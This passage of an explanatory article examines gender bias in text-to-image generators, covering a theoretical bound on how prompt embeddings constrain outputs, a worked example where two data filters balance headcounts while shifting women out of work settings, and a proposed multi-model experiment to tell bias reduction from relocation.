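They also prove a limit on how different the pictures for two prompts can be:

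$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{nurse}},\,p_{\text{woman nurse}})\;\le\; L\sqrt{T}\;\lVert e_{\text{nurse}}-e_{\text{woman nurse}}\rVert$$

The left side is 0 if the prompts "nurse" and "woman nurse" produce the same mix of pictures and 1 if the two mixes don't overlap. On the right, $e$ is a prompt's embedding, $T$ is the length of the generation process, and $L$ limits how sharply the network's predictions can change when the embedding changes. If the two embeddings are close enough, "nurse" must produce almost the same pictures as "woman nurse". The researchers acknowledge that this requires extremely close embeddings. Training can also make the network more sensitive to small differences between embeddings, which raises $L$ and allows the two mixes to differ more. The claim that balanced images may not be enough when the text encoder is biased is therefore better supported by the experiment than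 by the theorem.

### Two filters that cancel out

A dataset can also contain equal numbers of women and men without anyone balancing it. For example, a hypothetical dataset starts with 2,000 pictures, 500 each of women at work, women in posed portraits, men at work and men in posed portraits.

A sexual-content filter keeps 70% of the images of women at work, 90% of the portraits of women and all of the images of men. An aesthetic filter then keeps 40% of the remaining images of women at work, 80% of the remaining portraits of women and half of the images of men in each setting.

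| | Women at work | Women in portraits | Men at work | Men in portraits | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After the sexual-content filter | 350 | 450 | 500 | 500 | 44% |
| After the aesthetic filter | 140 | 360 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

The final dataset has equal numbers of men and women, so a headcount shows no bias. But only 28% of the women are now shown at work, down from 50%, while the men are still split evenly between work and portraits. Women therefore make up 36% of the people at work and 59% of those in portraits. A perfectly trained model would generate equal numbers of men and women for "a person" but nearly twice as many men as women for "a person at work".

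Reweighting by gender alone wouldn't help, because the totals already match. A developer's own fairness test might miss the problem. For *Imagen 3* (2024), Google counts the prompts whose pictures all fall into one category of perceived gender, age or skin tone. A model trained on this data would do well on the gender part of that test, since both prompts usually produce some women and some men.

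### An experiment that could tell reduction from relocation

To find out what each filter does, researchers would need to train at least four image generators from the same starting pool: one without either filter, one with each filter alone, and one with both. If the models reproduced the proportions in the example, the results would be:

| Training data | Women among all people | Women among people at work |
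|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 50% |
| Sexual-content filter only | 44% | 41% |
| Aesthetic filter only | 55% | 44% |
| Both filters | 50% | 36% |

Adding the aesthetic filter to the sexual-content filter raises women's share of all people in the images from 44% to 50%, but lowers their share of the people at work from 41% to 36%. This would count as shifting bias from one measure to another. Bias would count as reduced only if at least one skew shrank and none of the others grew by more than chance.

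The researchers would have to choose those other measures before training. Useful ones would cover settings and occupations, the ages and skin tones of the women and men shown, and prompts that name a disability or an LGBTQ+ identity. People should check a sample of the labels for each model separately, because software may recognise women more easily in one model's pictures than in another's.

Everything else should stay the same, including the captions, text encoder, architecture, number of training steps, guidance scale and test prompts. Prompts should not be rewritten, and the models should not be tuned on human preferences. A fifth model, trained on a random half of the pool, would show how much of any change came from having fewer pictures.

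For a single prompt, about 1,100 pictures per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 44% and 50% women. Because two training runs on the same data can also differ, each version needs several runs. Zeng's team averaged roughly 2,300 processor-hours per experiment, so at that rate three runs of each of the five versions would take about 35,000.
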